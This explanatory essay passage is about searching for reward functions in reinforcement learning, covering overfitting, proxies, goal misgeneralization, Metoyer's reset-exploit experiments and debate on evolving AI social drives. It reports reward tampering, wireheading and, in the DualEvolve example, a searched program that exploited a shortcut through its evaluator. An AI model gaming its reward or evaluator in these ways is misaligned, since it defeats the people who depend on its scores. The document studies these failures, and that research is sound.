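Booth and colleagues also changed the learning algorithm. They compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods: DDQN, which is a relative of Q-learning, and PPO and A2C, which learn by policy gradient. These methods take longer to train, so the researchers tested only 107 rewards that people had written for the task. Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, 0.13 between PPO and Q-learning, and slightly below zero for the other four pairs.

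One reward had an average fitness of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 138,900 and 15,000, so the difference shrank by nearly half. This looks like another case of the winner's curse, because the researchers had picked the reward for its unusually large difference.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, which is the same as fitness. Neither algorithm needed an added reward for drinking in this task. A reward found by searching with a weaker learner might have made them perform worse.

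### People and programs as searchers

The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or taken a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and train the best agent they could. They tried four rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from fitness alone, but 97% of participants added other rewards.

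Booth and colleagues then trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on each participant's rewards. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfit by the study's measure. For each of these 15, a reward they had tried earlier beat their final choice by more than 20,000 steps with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant had tried a reward that achieved 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that achieved 1,031. The measure is generous because a single large difference with any algorithm was enough, and some of those differences may have been luck.

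More than half of the participants (53%) also submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led an ideal planner to the right policy, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. For example, one participant gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the trip to the food was short, but when it was long, the agent could collect the most reward by staying at the water, hungry, and getting 0.5 at nearly every step.

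Most participants ranked the four states by how good each seemed and assigned the numbers to match, without considering how rewards add up over time. An automatic search avoids this mistake if its selection environments include opposite corners, because agents that stay at the water then score badly.

The experiment with 5,196 rewards applies directly to automatic searches because it was an exhaustive search in which no person judged the candidates. An automatic search may overfit to its learner even more than a person does. It tries hundreds or thousands of rewards with the same algorithm and settings, while a person tries four, so it has many more chances to find one that exploits the peculiarities of that setup.

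Many automatic methods fix the reward first and then adjust everything else around it, so Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the learner's settings together, as Elfwing and colleagues did. A reward found that way may still depend on its learner, though how much varies. For instance, Zheng and colleagues' learned reward worked for Q-learning agents even though they had developed it with a different kind of learner.

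### When a proxy wins

A proxy is something that correlates with fitness but is distinct from it, as sweetness correlates with energy. If a proxy and fitness coincide in every selection environment, a reward for the proxy scores at least as well as a reward for fitness itself, so the search does not select against it.

The search may even favor the proxy. Suppose the fig-eater could be rewarded either for a sweet taste or for a rise in blood sugar some time after the meal. In the selection forests, only figs are sweet. An immediate reward is easier to learn from, so animals rewarded for taste eat 50 figs in a lifetime, those rewarded for blood sugar eat 45, and the search selects the reward for taste. After the search, the animals move to a forest full of sweet berries that contain no energy. Those rewarded for taste fill up on berries and starve, while those rewarded for blood sugar soon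 ignore the berries and eat 45 figs as before.

Including a few berry forests in the search might not be enough. If they make up a fraction α of the selection environments, the reward for taste scores 50(1 − α) and the reward for blood sugar scores 45. The search therefore picks the reward for taste whenever α is below 0.1, and this is the correct choice for that mixture of forests. It becomes the wrong choice if berry forests later make up more than a tenth of the environments.

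In the experiments where a searched reward beat the fitness-based one, it did so by rewarding something that came earlier or more often than fitness, such as a half-open box. This advantage also makes searched rewards fragile, because such signals are useful only while they lead to fitness.

### When the agent learns another goal

An animal that fills up on worthless berries has learned to do what its reward function rewards. DeepMind (2020) argues that when agents exploit loopholes in their rewards, the cause is a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. If ripe figs have always grown on tall trees, the animal may learn to head for tall trees. In a forest where figs grow on bushes, it then walks skilfully to tall trees and finds nothing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps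 its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified.

A search for rewards can produce both failures in sequence. The outer loop rewards sweetness instead of energy, so the reward no longer matches fitness. In the inner loop, the agent then learns to seek tall trees instead of sweetness, so its goal no longer matches the reward. The agent's reward in the new forest distinguishes the two failures. An animal eating worthless berries gets plenty of reward but little energy, while an animal searching bare trees gets little of either. If the animal searching trees survives long enough, more learning can correct its attraction to them because the expected reward never comes, whereas more learning only strengthens the habit of eating berries.

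In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied the gap between the reward and the learned goal. In one experiment, a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. Most of the training mazes have the cheese in the top left corner, and in those mazes a mouse that heads for the corner does just as well as one that looks for cheese. The researchers varied the fraction of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, then tested the trained mice only in mazes where the cheese was not in the corner.

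The mice went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the randomly drawn training mazes. A similar threshold applied in a game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

The researchers also prove that a few exceptions may not help. Suppose the cheese is not in the corner in a fraction α of the mazes, and the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best. If it can end with any mouse within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce one that ignores the cheese.

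### Choosing environments that expose the proxy

The same paper tests a remedy in which a second program, the adversary, chooses training mazes where the mouse has high regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the mouse gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of those mazes until the mouse learns to look for cheese. Regret works better for this than low return, because an adversary that chose mazes with low returns could pick ones where the cheese is out of reach, which teach the mouse nothing.

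Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a mouse's regret stays within ε of the lowest achievable worst case, its return is within ε of the best possible in any mixture of the available mazes. Every version of the method they tried succeeded in the corner experiment when 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The strongest version succeeded in all three games with as few as one such level in 100,000. It could make small changes to existing levels, and the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level.

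Designers rarely know the best possible return. When the adversary had to estimate it from the best return so far, the same method did worse than training on random levels in the game of keys and chests. The adversary also can't select levels it never encounters, so if no training maze had the cheese elsewhere, the method worked only if the adversary's changes could move the cheese.

These experiments assume that the reward is correct in every maze, so they address only the gap between the reward and the learned goal. An adversary that measures regret by reward would never detect the worthless berries, because the animals eating them already get the maximum reward. To expose a bad searched reward, it would have to look for environments where agents trained on that reward achieve less fitness than they could. That is possible in principle, since the outer loop has a fitness function, but estimating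 regret for a single environment could require training agents there for whole lifetimes. Booth and colleagues mention a related method by He and Dragan (2021), which finds environments where a hand-written reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

A wider random selection of environments is simpler, but it has to include enough cases where likely proxies don't predict fitness to change the ranking. In the fig example, more than one forest in ten had to be such a case, and adding a thousand more forests without berries would have made no difference.

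### Several learners

A search can reduce its dependence on one learner by scoring each candidate with several, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. A reward of −0.05 for being hungry, 0 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither was the second-best of all 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.5 and came within 5% of the best at 0.99. A search using either discount factor alone would have chosen a different reward, but a search that averaged over both could have found this one.

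Testing each candidate reward with three learners takes three times as many lifetimes if each learner gets the full number. The outer loop can instead pick a learner at random for each lifetime, which keeps the total the same as with one learner. The sampling bound then applies to fitness averaged over both lifetimes and learners. But the scores become noisier, and a reward with a good average may still fail with one of the learners. As with environments, the result applies only to the kinds of learner used in the search.

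### Short reward functions

The sampling bound gives a reason to prefer short descriptions. If a reward function takes b bits to write down, there are at most 2ᵇ candidates, so ln |R| is at most 0.69b. The table below shows how many lifetimes per candidate would guarantee that every estimate is within 0.01, again with δ = 0.05:

| Reward function | Bits | Lifetimes per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weights with 16 possible values each | 48 | about 185,000 |
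| 12 weights stored as 32-bit numbers | 384 | about 1.3 million |
| Network with 33,000 weights of 32 bits | about 1.1 million | about 3.7 billion |

Counting bits exaggerates the risk of overfitting for large networks, because many different weights produce nearly the same reward. It still shows why rounding the weights or limiting program length makes a reward less likely to be selected by luck.

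Favoring short descriptions protects much less against proxies. "Reward sweetness" is about as short as a reward function can be, and a rule that also excluded worthless berries would be longer. A strong preference for brevity could therefore make the search choose the proxy even when some of its forests contain these berries. Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting searched rewards for unintended incentives before using them. This is at least practical for short formulas like theirs, but a person has to think of the berries to notice that the rule doesn't exclude them.

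### Held-out tests

Testing a reward in held-out environments can show that it is not robust before anyone relies on it, though the test doesn't make it more robust. The held-out environments have to differ in kind from those used in the search. If one collection of tasks is split at random, the test set shares the regularities of the rest, so it can expose a reward that won the search by luck but not one that relies on a proxy.

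In ScienceWorld, for example, Cheng and colleagues' sequence of searched rewards did twice as well as their single reward on familiar kinds of task, but the two did almost equally well on new kinds. Testing only familiar kinds would have overstated the sequence's advantage. The results don't show why that advantage nearly disappeared. The sequence may have rewarded the wrong behavior, the agents may have learned the wrong goal from a good reward, or they may have lacked the skills for the new tasks. Training agents from scratch on the new tasks with the searched reward would test the reward itself. Their scores would need to be compared with those of agents that learn the same tasks from fitness alone, since a low score might only mean that the tasks are hard.

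If a designer runs ten searches and keeps the one that does best in the held-out environments, those environments have become part of the selection, so the winner's curse applies to the held-out score as well.

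## A direct test of transfer and of resistance to an exploit

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer trained new agents from scratch on a held-out task using a reward function found by search, then trained more agents on the same reward, this time with an extra action available that reset their needs. The study, a single-author preprint from November 2026, used small grid worlds and roughly $30 of cloud computing. No replication or reply has appeared.

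Metoyer pre-registered the study by posting the search procedure, predictions and statistical tests in a public repository, with a timestamp, before the search began. Readers can therefore check that Metoyer didn't pick the tests after seeing the results.

### Reward as the relief of a need

The candidate rewards in this search follow an old theory about animals. In 1943 Hull proposed that the reduction of a drive, such as hunger, is a central cause of learning, as *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) recounts. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the idea into a formula. Each bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level called its setpoint. The drive D measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and the reward is the fall in drive:

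r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the drive is the square of an animal's food deficit. A meal that cuts the deficit from 4 to 3 then gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7. The same meal gives only 4 − 1 = 3 when the deficit starts at 2. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and eating past the setpoint is a punishment.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises these rewards keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states. They compared this to a walk in the hills, where climbs cancel descents and the net descent depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

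Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates a meal's effect from taste and smell, because an animal can't wait for digestion to find out. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. It would also explain why, in one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount to the stomach. Water in the stomach relieves thirst just as well, but the animal doesn't taste it.

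### Four needs and twelve numbers

Metoyer's agents have four needs, each a number h between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5. Each need belongs to one kind of event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or toggling, which means changing the state of a door or opening a box. At every step a need rises by its refill rate. When its event occurs, it falls by an amount called its relief. The drive is a weighted sum of squares:

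V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

At each step, the agent receives the task's own reward plus the fall in V. Weights range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight turns relief into a penalty. The search chooses a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need, twelve numbers in all.

These are the numbers in the reward that Metoyer selected from the main search, with the payment for the first event of each kind:

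| Event | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | First event pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first pickup, for example, lowers that need from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16. The need never refills, so a second pickup in the same episode gives no reward, and an agent can't gain reward by repeatedly dropping and retrieving a key. Only the need for new views refills, which takes about 258 steps.

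The total over an episode of T steps is easy to work out because each intermediate value of V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T) = V₀ − V_T

Sums of this kind are said to telescope. When all the weights are positive, V can't fall below zero, so no episode can pay more than V₀. For the reward in the table, V₀ is 0.64, the sum of the last column. Discounting doesn't raise the limit. The discounted total is

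V₀ − (1 − γ)(V₁ + γV₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²V_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹V_T

and everything after V₀ lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If some weights are negative, the limit is V₀ plus the sizes of those weights.

Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation. Here −V is the potential, but the episode ends before the last term becomes negligible, so the agent also gains a little by finishing with low needs.

### A limited reward that still failed

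A capped reward might seem hard to abuse, since an agent can gain only so much by gaming it. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* makes the related argument that objectives an agent can satisfy are likely to be much safer than ones it maximises without end, because they give it less reason to seek power.

In an earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a ceiling keeps an agent on task. The reward was hand-designed, with a starting drive of 0.75 and three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The agents learned with PPO in DoorKey-8x8, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Across four settings, 71 of 80 agents solved the task, meaning they succeeded in at least 90% of episodes by the end of training. When Metoyer repeated the runs with an action that set all the needs to zero, only 2 of 80 solved it. In a second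 task, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

For the agents with the reset, the best policy under their reward would have solved the task, but PPO didn't learn it. A failed episode can return at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts of DoorKey, Metoyer found a route that reached the goal with one or two resets and returned at least 1.46. The trained agents averaged about 0.7, and their choices were close to random.

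Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the reset made relief too easy to get. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions resets its needs about every seven steps, so it collects nearly all the available relief whatever else it does. Its reward then no longer indicates that picking up the key was useful.

Penalizing each press of the reset helped agents solve DoorKey. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents solved it, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing the reset at 0.1, one of 9 hypotheses out of 23 that failed. The study reports these failures in full, but its pre-registration is weaker than the later one because only Metoyer's own records show when the predictions were made.

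### CMA-ES against random search

In the later study, Metoyer ran two searches over the same twelve numbers to test whether a search would find a more robust reward than the hand-designed one. The main search used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) with ten candidates in each batch. Like other evolution strategies, CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around a best guess. After each batch, it also stretches the distribution along the directions in which good candidates lay. It widens the distribution if the guess keeps moving in the same direction and narrows it if successive moves cancel out.

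The covariance matrix describes the shape of the distribution, including which numbers tend to vary together. For instance, if the best candidates have large weights on both pickups and toggles, later candidates will tend to have both large weights or neither.

CMA-ES ran for 12 generations and produced 120 candidates. For comparison, Metoyer drew another 120 at random from the same ranges and published the list before the search. Using 120 candidates for each method was fair, but it gave CMA-ES little to learn from, since a covariance matrix for twelve numbers has 78 distinct entries.

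The selection environments were DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. Fitness was the area under the learning curve, or the agent's average success rate over training. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for agents that learn earlier. Metoyer trained three PPO agents per task with each candidate, for about 2 million steps per agent, and then trained ten new agents per task with the top three candidates from each search. The search took 1,440 training runs and the finalists took another 120, for a total of 1,560.

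| Finalist | Search score | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

Every CMA-ES finalist beat every random one on the search scores, but on fresh seeds every random finalist beat every CMA-ES one. Without this second round, CMA-ES would have looked clearly better. The winner's curse can explain why three finalists' scores fell, but not why the other three rose. Each generation or batch had its own set of seeds, and Metoyer suggests that differences between the sets may have contributed to these changes.

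Random search may have done well because the problem was easier than one would expect of a search over twelve numbers. Among all the candidates, Metoyer found that the better ones tended to have positive weights on pickups and toggles, with no refill for either. A random candidate has each of these four features half the time and all four one time in 16, so about seven of the 120 would have had all four. Metoyer proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it.

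### A third task

Metoyer kept the best finalist from each search, judged by the fresh scores, and trained 20 new agents with each reward on each of three tasks. The third, KeyCorridorS3R2, was held out. In it, the agent has to open the door of a side room, fetch a key and unlock another door to reach its target. "Novelty" in the table is a standard bonus for views the agent has seldom seen in the episode, and "hand-designed" is the reward from the earlier study. Each cell gives the average area under the learning curve and the number of agents out of 20 that solved the task:

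| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Novelty | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Hand-designed | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward beat novelty, the task reward alone and the random-search reward, as Metoyer had predicted.

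The choice of task partly explains the size of the gain. Metoyer considered four held-out tasks and kept those on which the better of two standard methods had an area between 0.05 and 0.85. Only KeyCorridorS3R2 qualified, at 0.053. Agents with the task reward alone learned almost nothing there, so many different rewards for handling keys and doors might have helped. Both selection tasks also consisted of fetching a key and opening a door, so the held-out task was a longer version of them. Even so, only 4 of the 20 agents solved it.

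The two searched rewards did about equally well on the selection tasks, where Metoyer's tests found no advantage for CMA-ES, but the CMA-ES reward did better on the held-out task. A designer who compared their fresh scores would have picked the random-search reward. That reward gave only about 0.01 for picking things up and slightly penalised dropping them, while the CMA-ES reward gave 0.16 for picking up and 0.24 for dropping. This could explain why the CMA-ES reward transferred better, though no experiment isolated the effect. Metoyer also warns against concluding that CMA-ES is the better search method, because the result compares only one reward from each search.

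The hand-designed reward did far better than either on KeyCorridorS3R2, and all 20 of its agents solved the task. For this kind of task, Metoyer had restricted its events to picking up a key and opening the initially locked door. The CMA-ES reward rewards opening a door only the first time, whatever kind of door it is. Metoyer suggests, again without testing it, that an agent in the corridor uses up this reward on an ordinary door before it reaches the locked one. The hand-designed reward's need for doors also refills, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two differences mattered.

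On UnlockPickup, one of the tasks used in the search, the CMA-ES reward scored 0.349, well above the 0.073 for a general-purpose hand-designed reward given for any pickup and any toggle. On the new task, the CMA-ES reward did worse than a reward designed by a person who knew which door mattered.

### A free reset

In the last experiment, Metoyer trained 40 new agents on DoorKey-8x8 with the CMA-ES reward. Half of them had a free action, never included in the search, that set all four needs to zero. For the other half, the same action did nothing.

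| | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the learning curve | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average searched reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Presses late in training, share of steps | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Agents with the reset learned less than agents trained on the task reward alone, which had an area of 0.286, although that comparison used different seeds. The agents with the reset instead gained 0.045 of searched reward per episode. Late in training, they pressed the reset less often than the 14.3% expected of an agent acting at random. As in the earlier study, their behaviour stayed fairly random, so they are better described as failing to learn the task than as becoming fixated on the reset.

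*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward. It can change the reward function, such as by rewriting the program that computes it, or it can change the information that the function receives. Metoyer's reset is the second kind, input tampering, because it changes the needs but not the formula. In an earlier thought experiment, Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" (2011), an agent could raise its reward by altering its own observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the delusion box to Olds and Milner's experiment, in which rats pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains.

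The thirsty animals that ignored the key that delivered water to the stomach were safe from this exploit. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, their reward came from the taste of water, so an action that relieved the need without any taste gave no reward. The weakness of that design is that saccharin gives reward without relieving any need. Metoyer's reward has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the needs themselves and rewards anything that lowers them.

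### Why the collapse was predictable

Metoyer predicted the collapse from a single number before training any of these agents. A press at the first step of an episode takes every need from 0.5 to 0, so it pays

0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

This is the most the searched reward can give in a whole episode, and the agent gets it in one step without moving. For comparison, an agent that solves DoorKey quickly gets a task reward of a little under 1.

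The press also removes the rewards that would have guided the agent. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill during an episode, so after one press the agent gets nothing for picking up the key or opening the door until the next episode. An agent that acts at random will usually press within its first few steps, before it reaches the key. Because these needs don't refill, agents can't farm the key for reward, but a single press is also enough to spoil the episode.

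A positive net gain from the first press doesn't always lead to collapse. When Metoyer penalized each press by 0.1 in the earlier study, the first press still brought a net gain of 0.65, but repeated pressing carried a heavy penalty, and all 20 agents solved the task. The prediction for the CMA-ES reward was right, but the sign of the initial net gain is only a rough guide, and Metoyer tested it on just one searched reward. By the same calculation, a first press under the random-search reward would bring a net gain of 0.175, but nobody has tested how agents would behave with that reward.

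### What a search can select against

Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that its environments contain. The collapse fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the hand-designed reward, which no search had selected, collapsed in the same way. The weakness comes from rewarding relief and then making relief freely available, so the search didn't create it, but also couldn't have detected it.

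A small change to the reward shows why. Keep the weights, reliefs and refill rates for pickups and toggles from the CMA-ES reward. Give the other two needs a weight of −1, no relief and no refill. These two needs then stay at 0.5 whatever the agent sees or drops, so they have no effect on its reward. But a reset takes both of them to 0, which costs 0.25 each, and a press at the start now pays

0.16 + 0.10 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.24

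With weights of +1, the same press would give a reward of 0.76. In an environment without a reset, the two versions give an agent identical rewards at every step, so running more lifetimes could not distinguish them by score. If the environment had a reset, the first press would bring a penalty under one version and a large reward under the other. Metoyer's search space therefore contained rewards that discourage the reset, but nothing in the search favoured them.

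This is only arithmetic, and nobody has trained agents on either version. A search might also find a resistant reward for unrelated reasons, for example if the weights that help most with a task also penalize tampering. To measure how much including an exploit helps, someone would have to run the search with the reset available and test the winning reward against both the reset and a different exploit. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits to the selection environments, along with tasks that differ more in structure, but hasn't run such a search.

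The rest of the evidence is also narrow, covering one held-out task, one exploit and one learning algorithm with one group of settings. Metoyer tried the reset only on DoorKey-8x8 and only without a penalty for using it. The earlier study suggests that a small penalty could change the result. A learner that explored differently might also find the policy that presses the reset once and then solves the task.

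Including an exploit in a search also helps only if using the exploit lowers fitness. The reset raises an agent's reward but doesn't improve its success rate, so any reward that led agents to rely on it would have scored lower in a search that included it. *DualEvolve* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for recommendation programs in which the shortcut was in the scoring. In one of two searches with full access to the evaluator's details, the winning program depended on a shortcut through the evaluator and couldn't run on a clean version. None of the 112 programs from searches with partial or no access used a shortcut. The paper recommends making the scoring inaccessible to anything the search can edit.

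## Could a search stand in for evolution when building an AI's drives?

The rewards in Metoyer's study only had to teach agents to handle keys and doors. The builders of an AI that learned by reinforcement and could run a company would also have to choose its reward function. They could easily reward the AI for profit, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about people. Natural selection produced drives that often lead humans to care about each other, although nobody designed them. An artificial search might likewise find social drives that nobody can yet write down. This is still an argument, based on neuroscience, evolutionary history and small experiments.

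### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a detailed theory of what those drives are. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch; the genome builds in its instincts, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and the circuits that send reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. In the fig-eater, the Steering Subsystem rewards sweetness and the Learning Subsystem finds the way to the tree.

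Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. Byrnes acknowledges this in the discussion below his 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, and thinks much of the dispute is over how broadly to define the term. The proposal to search for drives doesn't depend on the answer, as long as somebody builds an advanced AI that uses reinforcement learning.

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering part into three categories:

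- drives that an agent may need to become intelligent at all, such as curiosity
- everything else in the human steering part, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness
- anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

He expects developers to include the first and third categories by default, but not the second. Some high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of the usual social instincts, yet they understand the world perfectly well. If he is right, a search that scores agents only on capability may find curiosity, as Alet and colleagues' search did, but nothing in the scoring would favor kindness.

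Social drives are also hard to write down because the steering part has no direct access to what the learning part has learned. The cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a friend or a debt. *Reward Function Design*, a companion to the 2025 essay, uses spiders as an example. The genome can build a circuit that detects a big spider in view and makes the sight unpleasant, but not one that detects a spider the person knows is nearby but can't see. If the sight alone were unpleasant, people would learn to escape the unpleasantness by closing their eyes.

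Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this with predictors that learn which thoughts tend to go with the innate signal and can then trigger it themselves. Thinking about the hidden spider is then unpleasant too, and the thought of a distant friend in pain can hurt even though there is nothing to see. The reward in such cases depends on the agent's thoughts as well as its surroundings and behaviour.

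He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Many of the searched rewards described so far are behaviourist, including those for opening boxes, picking up flags and eating. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on what the agent has learned. Since a search can't use inputs that its designer leaves out, a search for human-like social drives would probably have to let the reward function read some of the agent's internal state.

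### Two paths, and a possible short cut

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AI safe. On the "controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence) path, developers decide what the AI should try to do, such as design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then build it to want that. On the "social-instinct AGI" path, they work out how human social drives work, edit them and build them into the AI. They would then trust the AI because they understood the drives that shaped its goals, even if they didn't know each goal. Byrnes recommends work on both paths but is more optimistic about the second, partly because humans show that it can work at least some of the time.

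In the 2025 essay, Byrnes argues that hardly anyone is working on the reward functions that either path would need. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He finds the same imbalance in the neuroscience that AI researchers draw on. He therefore calls for a field of reward function design that would study the brain's drives and new kinds of reward for AI.

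In a reply to the essay, a reader extends the question to today's language models. Developers also train these models by reinforcement, using rewards that a second model computes from written principles. This gives designers another way to specify the reward function, although the principles can be wrong and the second model can misapply them.

Byrnes describes his own candidate drives in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that friends and admired people think well of oneself, and he believes it leads to pride and to following social norms. He would leave out two other drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

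Designers might follow the second path without this neuroscience by using a search to try many social drives and keep those that led agents to treat others well. But this would lose much of what attracts Byrnes to the path. If the search produced a large neural network that nobody could understand, the designers would know only that it had worked in their tests.

### Byrnes on searching for drives

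In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes doubts that an automated search will produce a brain-like AI by discovering a learning algorithm and its reward calculator tangled together in one black box. He expects people to design the learning algorithm, then insert whatever reward function is easy and obvious and adjust it by trial and error. He does find it plausible that an outer loop will tune a few parameters in a program that people have designed and can read.

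One of his reasons is historical. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and built prototypes, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. Likewise, he writes, people invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, and automated searches for such algorithms had not led to state-of-the-art results.

That last point is now out of date. The essay was written when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and since then an update rule that Oh and colleagues found by meta-learning has outscored human-designed rules on Atari games. This weakens the argument from history, although people still designed the space of possible rules, so it is not the black box that Byrnes had in mind.

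His other, more general reason is that automated design works best for programs that need little computation and are too complicated for people to write, such as those that recognise trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer.

This test gives a mixed answer when applied to social drives alone. A full set of human drives is probably complicated, and a reward function takes little computation at each step. But testing a reward function takes a lot of computation, because an agent has to learn from it for a lifetime. Byrnes has also told critics that people shouldn't expect to get much information from outer loops, because they are slow. If each round of a search tests 100 candidates and keeps the best, the choice of winner provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. A thousand rounds provide at most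 about 6,600 bits, as much as 830 characters of plain text. A search that uses all the scores, or follows a gradient, can get more information from each round. It can also start with structure provided by people or a language model, which leaves fewer bits to find.

### Evolution as proof that it can be done

Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, gives evolution much more credit. He has proposed testing AI designs in sealed simulated worlds, where the agents know nothing about computers and don't know they are in a simulation. Designers could then observe how the agents treat each other before releasing any design.

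When a reader objected that altruistic agents would require a solution to the alignment problem, Cannell replied that evolution had already found an approximate one, on two levels. It aligned human brains with the spread of human genes, as shown by his rough count of 10 billion humans and a few million of all other great apes. It also aligned people with each other, through altruism that began among relatives who share genes. He wants to reproduce this second kind of alignment in an AI.

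However, Cannell doesn't want to reproduce it by evolution. When asked whether he planned to use evolutionary simulations to find altruistic agents, he answered "Nah" and pointed out that the Wright brothers had learned from watching birds bank. He expects loose reverse engineering to be far faster. He also thinks a simple goal may be enough. An AI could try to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they want in the long run, without having to model what that is.

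Byrnes and Cannell both treat human kindness as evidence that suitable drives exist, and both would rather work out how those drives function than search for them blindly. Evolution's success shows that selection can produce such drives, but not how often it would, because humans would hardly be discussing the question if selection had failed to produce them in humans. Many other animals show little concern for anyone outside their family.

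### What evolution had to work with

Evolution also had far more time than any search could have. Suppose human social drives evolved over 6 million years in a population of 100,000, with 25 years to a generation. That makes 240,000 generations and 24 billion lifetimes. Suppose also that a simulated agent needs 20 years of experience and a computer can run it a thousand times faster than real time, so each lifetime takes about a week. With 100,000 computers, a whole generation can run at once, but the generations have to run one after another, so the process would take 4,800 years even with more computers.

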